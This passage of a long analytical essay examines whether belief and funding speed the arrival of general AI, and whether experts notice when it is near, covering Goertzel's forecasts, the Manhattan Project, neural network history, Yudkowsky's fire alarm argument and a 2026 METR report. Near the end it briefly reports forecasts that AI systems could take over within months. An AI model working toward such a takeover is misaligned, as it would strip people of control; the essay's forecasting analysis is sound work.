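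This step makes a large difference to the forecast. Suppose someone gives a superhuman AI researcher a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and top-expert-dominating AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028. That implies about a 70% chance that, if the researcher arrives in 2027, top-expert-dominating AI follows by the end of that year. Someone who puts that follow-on chance at 20%, because other fields supply data slowly, gets a 14% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 without disputing any of Anthropic's figures.

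## Can belief that a problem is solvable matter more than technical progress?

A formula for research output includes the people, money and machines already at work on a problem, but doesn't explain why anyone started. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", has argued for twenty years that the decision to start matters most. On this view, general AI could arrive quite soon if enough of the right people believed it was possible and tried to build it.

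Goertzel gave an estimate of ten years in a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The singularity is the point at which machines become so much more intelligent than people that the world changes faster than anyone can follow. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at a conference three years after the talk, Goertzel announced that only seven years were left, but added that the original estimate had been ten years only "if we really tried".

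### The argument for ten years

Goertzel pointed out that hardly anyone had worked seriously on general AI. Most AI researchers in 2006 were improving programs for single tasks, such as recognising speech, so their past progress was weak evidence of how long a determined effort to build general AI would take. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had extended trends in computing power to predict human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Goertzel thought the right people, focusing on the right questions, could reach these milestones far sooner, so the date depended partly on what people chose to work on.

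One of Goertzel's examples was George Dantzig, a doctoral student at Berkeley who arrived late for a statistics class in 1939 and copied two problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework. He handed in solutions some days later, not knowing that the problems were well known and unsolved. Goertzel concluded that people may fail to solve a problem because everyone has told them how hard it is. His other example was the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, which showed how quickly a country could reach a difficult goal once it gave outstanding people whatever they needed.

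The Dantzig story is weak evidence, because nobody tells stories about students who mistook an open problem for homework and got nowhere. Thousands of amateurs have been certain they could divide any angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass, which is impossible. Dantzig's problems also happened to be solvable by one able person using existing mathematics.

A better argument that belief matters comes from how people decide what to fund. Suppose a project costs $10 million and success would be worth $1 billion. A funder who cares only about the average return should pay if they think the chance of success is above 1%. If their estimate rises from 0.5% to 2%, the project goes from no funding to full funding. A small change of opinion can therefore start a new field, whereas doubling the number of researchers in an established field usually speeds it up by much less than a factor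 of two.

We can write the claim as a rough formula:

date of success = the later of (the date when the necessary ingredients exist, the date when someone commits to the goal) + the time the work takes

Belief mainly affects when people commit to solving a problem. If everything needed to solve the problem is already available, each year of disbelief delays success by a year. If something is still missing, committing early helps only if it leads someone to produce it sooner.

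### What would researchers have done with $100 billion?

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 participants at a March 2009 conference for people interested in building general AI. All but four were doing AI research. They estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing as human in conversation (the Turing test), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human intelligence. They also estimated how these dates would change if general AI research received $100 billion a year.

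According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of passing the Turing test were 2020, 2040 and 2075. The imagined funding moved the predictions by only a few years. (Some of the forms said $1 billion by mistake, which makes the size of the effect harder to interpret.)

Several respondents thought that so much money would slow the field down, because "many scholars would focus on making money and administration". Another expected it to increase corruption and the suppression of dissenting views. Many believed that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and one argued that researchers would have to build each generation of tools with the previous one, which would take time whatever the budget. Several recommended giving modest sums to a variety of groups rather than funding a "Manhattan Project" devoted to a single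 approach. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version, also reports that the experts were especially sceptical of concentrating money on a few approaches.

Goertzel and colleagues thought these doubts were probably sincere, since the respondents would have benefited from the money. But members of a small community outside the mainstream might have expected most of the $100 billion to go to their rivals.

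The survey supports only half of Goertzel's argument. The respondents agreed that a few people with the right ideas could matter enormously, but no specific method had strong support from more than a few of them. Probability theory had the most support, and neural networks were also on the list of methods.

Companies have since carried out something like the experiment, and now spend more than $100 billion a year on data centres, largely for AI. The results have been much better than the respondents expected. In 2009 nobody had shown them a reliable way to make AI more capable by spending more money, so their scepticism was reasonable.

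### A Sputnik for AI

LessWrong's *AGI Sputnik Moment* traces its title phrase to a 2011 interview with Goertzel. The Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957 convinced the public that space technology was practical, and led the American and Soviet governments to fund it for decades. Goertzel hoped that an equally impressive demonstration of general AI would change outsiders' minds and bring in money, including for his own project, OpenCog.

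Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, defined an AGI Sputnik moment as an achievement that makes the public and policy makers think useful human-level AI is possible in the short to medium term. They thought a ban would be hopeless after that, because some countries would carry on for the benefits and diplomats would negotiate more slowly than engineers worked. They thought governments might have time to agree a treaty only if the achievement turned out to be misleading and progress then stalled.

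In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom included this surge of interest in an account of how fast an AI might improve:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement takes. Bostrom expected effort to rise once a project looked promising, because more people would want to work on it and fund it. If effort triples while recalcitrance stays the same, the system improves three times as fast. Later the AI itself might supply most of the effort.

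The first step is hard to dispute, but it gives little support to the second. Promising projects often attract more interest without growing large enough to compete with the rest of the world's research. Bostrom's argument works only if the surge in interest is unusually large, or if the problem becomes unusually easy at about the same time.

The original Sputnik helped keep AI funded, but only moderately. By 1960, Moravec writes, the first reasoning and translation programs had performed poorly and enthusiasm was fading. But Sputnik had made American officials afraid of another technological surprise, so they kept supporting AI "moderately, just in case". That support paid for machines costing a few million dollars, whereas the pioneers had used the largest computers of their day. Officials were afraid of missing out, but they had no evidence that any particular method would work.

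ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, came much closer to what Goertzel had in mind. IFLScience's *Top computer scientist thinks super intelligent AI could be here by 2029* reports that he credits language models with making the world aware of AI's potential, though he does not think they are the path to general AI. Investors disagreed and put most of their money into larger language models. A successful demonstration persuades people both that the goal is possible and that they should copy the method. Goertzel had wanted people to believe the goal was possible, but OpenCog could not benefit much from their copying language models.

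### From fission to the bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938. President Roosevelt approved plans to build the plants for an atomic bomb in June 1942, and the Manhattan Project tested the first bomb in July 1945. The decision to build the bomb therefore came three and a half years after the discovery, and the first test came about three years after the decision.

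Before fission was discovered, belief in a nuclear chain reaction was not enough to produce one. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the idea in 1933, when many of his colleagues doubted that anyone could extract useful energy from atoms. He applied for a patent and looked for an element that would sustain such a reaction, but did not find one. He needed the discovery of fission, which Hahn and Strassmann made without trying to build a bomb.

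After the discovery of fission, belief that a bomb was feasible mattered a great deal. Early estimates suggested that a bomb would need tons of uranium, far too much for an aeroplane to carry. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists working in Birmingham, calculated that about 600 grams of pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, could sustain an explosive chain reaction. Their memorandum led the British government to set up a committee, whose report helped persuade the Americans in 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

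The real figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, more than eighty times as much. A bomb was still practical, but the governments had decided to pursue it partly because they greatly underestimated the difficulty. This resembles Dantzig's experience, except that the error was about the amount of work and the physicists had good grounds for thinking the goal possible.

A more determined government might have saved a year or two of the three and a half years, but not all of them. The project depended on discovering plutonium and measuring how readily different materials split, and researchers did both in that time.

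Fission was discovered in Germany, and German scientists began official work on it in 1939. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and reduced its role in the research. Germany spent roughly a thousandth of the $2 billion the United States spent. Historians disagree about whether German physicists had overestimated the uranium they needed, and Germany also had far less industrial capacity to spare. Even so, the two countries started with similar knowledge, and only the United States, whose leaders committed to the project, built a bomb.

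Several of the AI researchers surveyed in 2009 used "Manhattan Project" to mean a crash programme that follows one approach. The real project followed several, building plants for three ways of separating uranium as well as reactors to make plutonium. When its first design for a plutonium bomb proved unworkable in 1944, the scientists switched to another.

The Manhattan Project's leaders could back several routes to a bomb because they had a short list from physics and could measure progress on each. Nobody could have written such a list for general AI in 2006. A government that matched the project's budget would still have had to choose among dozens of research programmes with no agreed way of comparing them.

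### Neural networks and weak machines

AI researchers knew about neural networks, one of the right approaches, for decades but largely ignored them. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that neural networks with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot learn some very simple tasks, such as telling whether exactly one of two switches is on. Networks with more layers can, but nobody then had a good way to train them, and Minsky and Papert suspected that extending the method would be fruitless. Funding for neural networks had already begun to shrink, and most of the field worked on programs that reason with explicit symbols and rules.

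The missing training method, backpropagation, works backwards from a network's error to find how much each connection contributed to it. Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis. Few people noticed, and it became popular only in 1986, after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed what it could do. Disbelief may therefore have delayed the field by as much as twelve years.

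Whether those years would have brought success sooner depends on how fast the available computers were. Moravec, who blamed AI's long stall on shrinking budgets, estimates that AI programs ran at about one million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that revived interest in neural networks in 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 operations to train. At one operation per instruction, a typical AI laboratory's computer in 1975 would have needed about 16,000 years to train it, so belief in neural networks could not have made up for the lack of computing power.

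Moravec says AI programs in 1998 could use about 500 million instructions a second. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken 32 years. But the fastest supercomputer did 1.5 trillion operations a second and could have finished the training in about four days at full speed, or more realistically in a few weeks. Such machines cost tens of millions of dollars. The project would also have needed more than a million labelled photographs, which were much harder to collect before people had filled the web with pictures. Still, with enough money and conviction, someone could probably have built a similar network several years before AlexNet.

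Moravec's explanation also depends partly on attention. Besides the shortage of money, he partly blames John McCarthy and others, who did not think AI needed supercomputers and taught generations of students the same. They expected to reproduce intelligence by writing down the conscious steps of human thought. Moravec calls this a "giant mistake", because most of what people do intelligently is unconscious and takes an enormous amount of computation.

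In a published exchange with Moravec, Hanson asked why funders should not give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest if computing power was the limit. Moravec replied that moving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would have given each remaining site a hundred times the power, equivalent to about seven years of hardware progress. But he thought the political reaction would probably have cut total funding by 90%. The field also depended on the support of its researchers, most of whom would have lost their jobs.

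Hanson also objected that many researchers had deliberately avoided subjects such as vision and speech, where computing power was the obvious limit, and had chosen subjects where they thought the difficulty was giving a program enough knowledge. Progress in subjects like vision and speech cannot show that faster computers would have helped with the others. This criticism was fair in 1998 but is weaker now, because large neural networks have learned much of that knowledge from text, without anyone entering it by hand.

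Chess was prestigious enough for IBM, Cray and other companies to lend their best computers and engineers, and chess programs improved steadily from atrocious play in the 1950s to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997. However, powerful hardware helped little when it was poorly suited to the work. Several AI laboratories received a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on one, but communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about twice the performance of the computer on his desk.

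### The decision to scale

Language models are a more recent and better-dated test. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in June 2017. OpenAI announced GPT-3, which used essentially the same design on a far larger scale, in May 2020. Outsiders estimate that training it cost a few million dollars. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same training would have cost about 2.3 times as much in 2017, which several companies could easily have afforded.

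GPT-3 appeared only fifteen months after OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, and had 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion. Training compute rose about a hundredfold. Falling computing prices would account for a factor of about 1.4 over that period, and nearly all of the rest came from a decision to buy more compute.

For almost three years this large and cheap improvement was available and nobody made it, not even Google, which had invented the design and owned more computers than OpenAI. This is about the best case there is for Goertzel's view. But believing earlier could not have saved more than about three years, because before 2017 developers would have had to scale up a worse design.

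OpenAI's confidence also rested on measurements. In January 2020, its researchers published scaling laws for the errors of language models. Like Frisch and Peierls's calculation, these laws gave people outside the group a number they could use to judge whether a much bigger project was worth funding. The laws did not predict which abilities would appear as the errors shrank, so the decision to fund one still took some faith.

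Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2020, divides the history differently in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, with another age of research starting in 2026. On this account, the commitment of 2020 succeeded because eight years of research had produced something worth scaling. If he is also right about the present, extra money alone will now bring the arrival of superintelligence forward by less than it did before. Measured abilities have kept rising quickly in 2026, but this doesn't show whether he is right, because companies have been adding new training methods as well as compute.

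### Confident efforts that failed

In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason, translate and converse. It cost about $400 million. The researchers chose logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules, and designed and built special machines with many processors to do it quickly. The machines never came close to the conversational abilities the project's founders had hoped for, and ordinary computers soon matched their speed.

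The project had money, talented people and official confidence. Its announcement alone helped to prompt large computing programmes in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe, so it worked as a Sputnik moment without demonstrating anything. Goertzel and colleagues report that several respondents to the 2009 survey cited it as a well-funded effort that failed because it followed a single paradigm.

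This diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. Even if the Japanese project had spread its money across several approaches, including neural networks, it would still have had to run them on 1980s computers, which could not have produced language models as capable as today's by any method we know of. The project shows that belief and money are not always enough, but we can't tell from its failure whether the lack of varied approaches or the lack of computing power mattered more.

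Richard Nixon made a similar bet outside computing in 1971, when he asked Americans to fight cancer with the kind of effort that had produced the atomic bomb and the moon landings. Twenty years later the American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, was slightly higher. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke and detection and treatment have improved. Cancer turned out to be many diseases, and in 1971 biologists did not understand how any of them began. The physicists who worked on the atomic bomb in 1942 already had most of the basic science they needed.

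### What became of the ten years

Goertzel has revised his dates repeatedly. At a 2018 conference, he said that human-level AI was less than ten years away and joked that it would arrive on 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018). The NESS's *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024) discusses his later forecast of three to eight years. In 2026, he wrote in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, an appeal for partners in a new organisation, that human-level general AI could emerge in 12 to 18 months but might easily take 36 to 48.

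| Year of forecast | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Singularity in ten years, if people really try | 2016 |
| 2009 | Seven years left, on the same condition | 2016 |
| 2018 | Human-level AI in less than ten years | Before 2028 |
| 2024 | General AI in three to eight years | 2027–2032 |
| 2026 | Human-level general AI in 12–18 or 36–48 months | 2027–2030 |

The first forecast was wrong if we ignore its condition that people really try. The condition makes the forecast almost impossible to test, because nobody ran a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build general AI between 2006 and 2016. Goertzel can fairly say that people didn't really try, but that doesn't show the forecast was right.

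A sympathetic reader might count Goertzel's ten years from the release of ChatGPT, as the point when people began to try. That period ends in November 2032, and many current forecasts put general AI before then. On this reading, Goertzel's only mistake was about when a serious effort would begin, not how long it would take.

That is too generous, because he also thought the necessary ideas were already available. In 2018 he still said that general AI needed no "fundamentally new algorithms", only different ways of connecting existing ones. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) reported his view that deep neural networks would stall fairly soon and that this would trigger a revolution in general AI. GPT-3 appeared that same year, and most of the subsequent money went to deep neural networks, the approach he had expected to stall.

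Hardware would also have been a serious problem in 2006. The world's fastest supercomputer did about 2.8 × 10^14 operations a second, so it would have taken eleven years to do a training run of 10^23 operations, roughly the size of GPT-3's, and GPT-3 was nowhere near a general AI. A government could have paid for a hundred such machines and finished in about six weeks, but it would not have known what to run on them, because nobody had yet designed the transformer.

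Goertzel has more recently given attention a smaller role. In Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a recorded debate, Goertzel dates human-level AI to 2029 and says that progress has basically followed Kurzweil's path, in which software catches up as computers approach the power of the brain. If a trend that Kurzweil extended in 2005 gives the right date, the neglect Goertzel complained of in 2006 did not delay general AI very much. The two views are partly compatible, since enthusiastic investors have paid for many of the recent computers. But someone who finds the trend convincing has less reason to think that a few dedicated people could have built general AI a decade earlier than it predicts.

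Goertzel still thinks the companies are taking the wrong approach. He writes that tenfold increases in training compute now produce only about twofold improvements on benchmarks, and that general AI needs persistent memory and a way of inspecting its own reasoning. The first claim is hard to reconcile with a time horizon that doubles every few months, though recent gains have come from more than training compute. A reader of the essay replied to the second claim that coding agents already do something similar when they write out their reasoning as a program, run it and examine the result. Goertzel could still be right about the last steps to general AI, but the companies have got much further with their approach than he expected in 2020.

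Even Goertzel's joke about his birthday is hard to check. After Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman suggested that general AI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, compared the model with tests researchers had proposed over the years. Its paper *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

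Suppose Goertzel had persuaded a government in 2006 that general AI was possible, and it had given him $100 billion. He would probably have spent much of it on systems like OpenCog, which combine several kinds of reasoning and learning. Some of the money might have gone to neural network research or to computers that other people later used, which might have brought the date forward by a few years. The date would have moved much further if the government had also known that neural networks would keep improving with scale. Persuading people could achieve a lot in 2006 because hardly anyone believed in general AI. By 2026 investors needed little persuasion, and anyone hoping to bring the date much further forward would have to find a better method or pay for much more computing.

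## Does a field notice when its goal is near?

By 2026 many people in AI thought that general AI was close, and some were frightened of it. Their alarm, like other people's calm, is evidence about the date only if people in a field can tell when they are near their goal. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that they usually can't, and that no clear sign will come before general AI arrives.

### The fire alarm argument

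The argument starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. When three ordinary students sat together, nobody reported it in five of the eight groups.

Yudkowsky thinks the students in groups were afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm removes this fear. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. But everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so they can all leave without embarrassment.

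On this view, general AI will have no such alarm, because people can explain away every sign. Nobody knows how hard a task is until a machine does it, and the first impressive tasks machines manage tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, researchers learned that a computer could play superb chess without general methods, but little about how close general methods were.

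Yudkowsky inferred from articles by leading AI scientists that they would believe general AI was near only if they saw how to build it with the tools they had, stopped finding their own work difficult, or met a machine that seemed intelligent in conversation. He expected none of this to happen until general AI practically existed. Researchers at the frontier always find their work hard, because they move on to harder problems as their tools improve. He estimated that one graduate student in 2017 could do in a week almost anything the whole field could have done with neural networks five years earlier.

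From 2022, many people thought ChatGPT could hold an intelligent conversation, but most of them decided that conversation was a weaker test than they had assumed. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that every sign is open to argument. But intelligent conversation came early, which contradicts his claim that this sign would come too late to be useful.

The date also depends on what the most knowledgeable researchers can do, but most researchers judge it by what they know themselves. If a typical researcher can't see how to build general AI, that is weak evidence that the leading project can't either. Yudkowsky suspected that confident statements about distant dates were not based on any model of progress. At one conference, he asked a panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One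 named a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to.

The second forecast only just held. Language models still scored about 70% in early 2019, and one reached 90% that summer. So the panellist could forecast about two years ahead, which is roughly as far as Yudkowsky thought possible.

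### Wright, Rutherford and Fermi

Yudkowsky's historical examples are people who helped make a discovery while still thinking it was far away. The best example is Wilbur Wright, who recalled in a 1908 speech that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903.

But Wright said this at a low point. The brothers' 1901 glider had produced only about a third of the lift they expected. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and found that the published figures they had relied on were misleading. Their 1902 glider flew well, and by the end of that year they were designing a powered aeroplane. The people closest to the work therefore had about a year's warning, and almost nobody else had any. In October 1903, ten weeks before the flight, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take one million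 to ten million years.

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in September 1933 that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Yudkowsky describes this as a remark about fission, but nobody discovered fission until five years later. Rutherford meant the method physicists then used, firing particles at atoms one at a time, and he was right that it would always consume more energy than it released. He may also have been less sure than his public statement suggested. Maurice Hankey, a senior British official, recalled Rutherford advising him privately that someone in government should keep an eye on the subject.

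The third example is Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor. Yudkowsky writes that three years earlier Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. According to Szilard's memoirs, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in early 1939, nearly four years before the reactor ran, and when a colleague asked what that meant, he said ten per cent. This was a reasonable guess, because nobody had yet measured whether fission releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Within about two months, Fermi's and Szilard's groups had both found that it releases extra neutrons.

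Physicists in general also noticed quickly. They published about a hundred papers on fission within a year of its discovery, and by 1940 those in America were withholding results that might help Germany. The public learned nothing until Hiroshima because governments kept the work secret.

Of the three, only Wright was both at the leading edge of his field and badly wrong shortly before success, and he soon had better information. The examples support Yudkowsky's point that outsiders see much less than insiders, but they are weaker evidence that insiders see nothing.

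Yudkowsky also chose his examples because they ended in success. Historians record the scientist who said "fifty years" and was wrong, but have no reason to mention the many who said it of other inventions and were right. He grants that people also called flight decades away when it was, but argues that the remark sounds the same when the invention is near.

Experts can predict a long wait just before a discovery without making a mistake. Suppose success depends on a lucky idea that has a 1 in 50 chance of turning up each year. Until the idea turns up, the expected wait stays at fifty years, so a well-informed expert would say "fifty years" right up to the discovery and be correct about the odds each time.

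Calm among experts is still some evidence that success is not near. Suppose leading researchers say "decades away" in 95% of cases where success is more than five years off and in 70% of cases where it is closer, and otherwise say "soon". Someone who starts with a 20% estimate of success within five years should lower it to about 16% after hearing "decades away", or raise it to 60% after hearing "soon". Alarm is more informative than calm in this example because false alarms are rare. If researchers raised them in 20% of cases instead of 5%, hearing "soon" would raise the estimate only to about 27%.

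False alarms also do harm by making people slower to respond to better evidence, according to *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The most easily alarmed person raises each alarm first, and too early. Others rightly dismiss it, then keep dismissing it out of habit after the evidence improves. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule in 2022 for saying that one of the company's language models was sentient.

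### Are people hiding their fear?

Grace (2021), who also led the surveys of AI researchers, agrees that groups often react too slowly but thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was also ringing. A 1979 fire in a Woolworths shop in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm mostly waited until someone in a vest told them to leave.

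In Grace's account, groups usually respond to danger gradually. For example, one person asks whether anyone else smells smoke, another goes to look, and the concern either grows or fades. Scientists became worried about the ozone layer and genetic engineering in roughly this way, without a single event settling the matter. A field could therefore notice that its goal was near without an alarm.

Grace also doubts that shame about fear explains the experiment. The students who stayed said they had thought the smoke was steam, smog or, in two cases, a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. In an earlier experiment, people were slow to help in an emergency when they knew others were aware of it, even though nobody could see how they reacted. People find it just as hard to do many things that involve no fear, such as wearing a cape in public. Grace suspects people dislike standing out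 in general.

Which explanation is right matters for forecasting. If researchers hide their fear, their public dates are later than their private ones, and we should adjust for that. If they only dislike standing out, their public dates may be earlier or later than their private ones. For example, a researcher surrounded by people who expect superintelligence in 2027 may find it awkward to say 2045. Grace notes that once a danger divides people into camps, whether they are embarrassed to voice it or to stay silent depends on their camp.

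One detail of the original experiment supports a simpler explanation, that people may look around less when they are with others. Students who were alone typically noticed the smoke in under five seconds, while in groups the first person to notice took about twenty. A field in which everyone works on the same few methods might have the same problem.

### Neglect and sudden jumps

Relying on concern to grow gradually works only if progress gives gradual signs. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects it to, because so many people are now paying attention to AI. When something is obviously valuable, many people work on it and make each small improvement as soon as it becomes possible, so no large one is left to find. Performance can jump on measures that nobody cares about, because possible improvements may go unused for years. Christiano attributes the success of AlphaGo, the DeepMind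 program that beat a Go champion in 2016, partly to how little anyone had previously invested in computer Go.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate, and would be hard to miss. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, with little such warning, at about one in three.

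Critics reply that even in a crowded field, few people may be working on the approach that eventually succeeds. In 1903 many people were building balloons and airships, but few were working on aeroplanes. More recently, no company scaled up the transformer for almost three years after it was introduced.

AI Impacts tested the general pattern on the history of technology. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers collected around ninety suggested cases of sudden progress, looked for data on them, and compared each new record with an extension of the earlier trend. They measured each jump by how many years it was ahead of that trend. If a quantity had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

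AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) reports 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress across 38 trends, including 39 of a century or more. Many of the older trends were so patchy that a surprising record meant little. Only ten events produced a jump of over a century from a clear trend, among them nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

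The results by type of trend bear most directly on Christiano's claim.

| What the trend measures | Trends | Jumps of 10+ years | Jumps per trend | Trends with a jump of 100+ years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product that is not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 11 |
| A technical feature, such as the brightness of a lamp | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
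| Other | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 |

Sudden jumps were about fourteen times as common in features that were nobody's main goal as in the performance people were paying for. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, shows how this can happen. It broke the altitude record by more than two centuries' worth of progress, but it fired small shells and was barely accurate enough to hit a city. Engineers could perhaps have built one earlier if anyone had wanted to.

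This supports Christiano, though less strongly than the table suggests. The researchers looked for trends they expected to jump, and only six of the trends measure a product's main performance. At least half of the 73 jumps in the first row come from two subjects, tall structures and large ships. The researchers also did not directly compare neglected trends with popular ones. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists as an open question whether effort makes jumps rarer.

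Nuclear weapons do not fit the pattern neatly. During an enormous effort, the energy released per kilogram of explosive jumped by about seven thousand years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth spending billions on, so the attention arrived all at once. The jump was in a single feature, though, and AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost of a given amount of explosive power.

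Some jumps were predictable to anyone watching the right trend. The time to cross the Atlantic fell gradually for decades as ships got faster, then dropped abruptly in 1919, when two airmen flew across at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been improving steadily since 1903 but did not affect the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. AI could cross a similar threshold in research. If AI systems speed up research only slightly until they can do nearly all of it, steady improvement in their abilities might cause progress to accelerate suddenly.

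The study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of ten years' progress or more. But that is a very high bar in such a fast-moving field. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump would mean about 17 doublings at once, a roughly 145,000-fold increase. Progress could be smooth by this standard and still surprise nearly everyone. Smooth progress always gives signs, but people may have only months to act on them.

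### The alarm of 2026

METR's report on Anthropic was a rough test of these ideas. It gave outsiders information from the leading edge of the field, which Yudkowsky had said they lack, and it reached the general public. On 5 November 2026, the day it came out, the news agency AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Mowshowitz describes how the AI Futures Project and several well-known people changed their forecasts within two weeks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. His change is striking because he had been the leading defender of gradual progress. If he is right about the next year, his own economic prediction will probably fail, since world output is nowhere near doubling in four years.

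Mowshowitz says many others were sceptical, and Tadepalli became sceptical after first accepting METR's findings. It is not known whether typical experts changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave its dates in the spring, before the report.

Other warnings that autumn were mainly about danger and conduct. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. In November more than a thousand people, from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". People could sign it just as readily whether they expected superintelligence in 2027 or 2050, so the number of signatures is very weak evidence about the date.

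The revised forecasts are better evidence, but they came suspiciously close together. Mowshowitz complains that many of these people should have changed their minds months earlier, since METR's report mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. He also worries that some are now overreacting by expecting superintelligence in 2027. If most of the information was already public, the report may have acted partly as what Yudkowsky calls a fire alarm, making it respectable to say what people already suspected.

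A more charitable explanation is that the forecasters were responding to the same evidence. A company that sells AI has an interest in exaggerating its progress, so an independent check is new evidence even if it only confirms what the company claimed. Forecasters who learn of it on the same day should change their forecasts together. At least some of them do seem to have been following evidence. The AI Futures Project had moved its dates later before it moved them earlier, and Tadepalli changed position over a specific point about experimental compute, just as others were becoming more alarmed.

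Yudkowsky seems to have been right that any sign would be arguable. Grace had pointed out that people have to build fire alarms, and the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy was something similar. But METR's estimate was too imprecise to show whether the company had crossed it, so this alarm was arguable too. Yudkowsky was less right in expecting most experts to keep calling general AI distant until it was very near, since more than a thousand employees of the leading companies had already spoken up in their July statement on automated AI research. Either general AI is very near or experts speak up earlier than he expected, and the statement alone isn't enough to tell which.

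Anyone using these shifts as evidence also has to avoid counting the same report several times. Suppose a reader gives superintelligence by 2030 a 20% chance and thinks METR's findings are three times as likely if it is coming by then as if it isn't. The report should raise the reader's estimate to about 43%. If the reader then sees four forecasters move after reading the same report, and treats each move as separate evidence of equal strength, the estimate rises to 98%.

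## Do forecasts and warnings change the date, or the time left to prepare?

METR's report changed many people's forecasts, and those forecasts may change what companies and governments do. A forecast is reflexive if it changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. If a company reads that superintelligence is three years away and builds data centres to get there first, the forecast makes the date earlier. If a government reads the same forecast and restricts training, the forecast makes it later. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasts of a distant date can also slow AI development, because investors lose interest.

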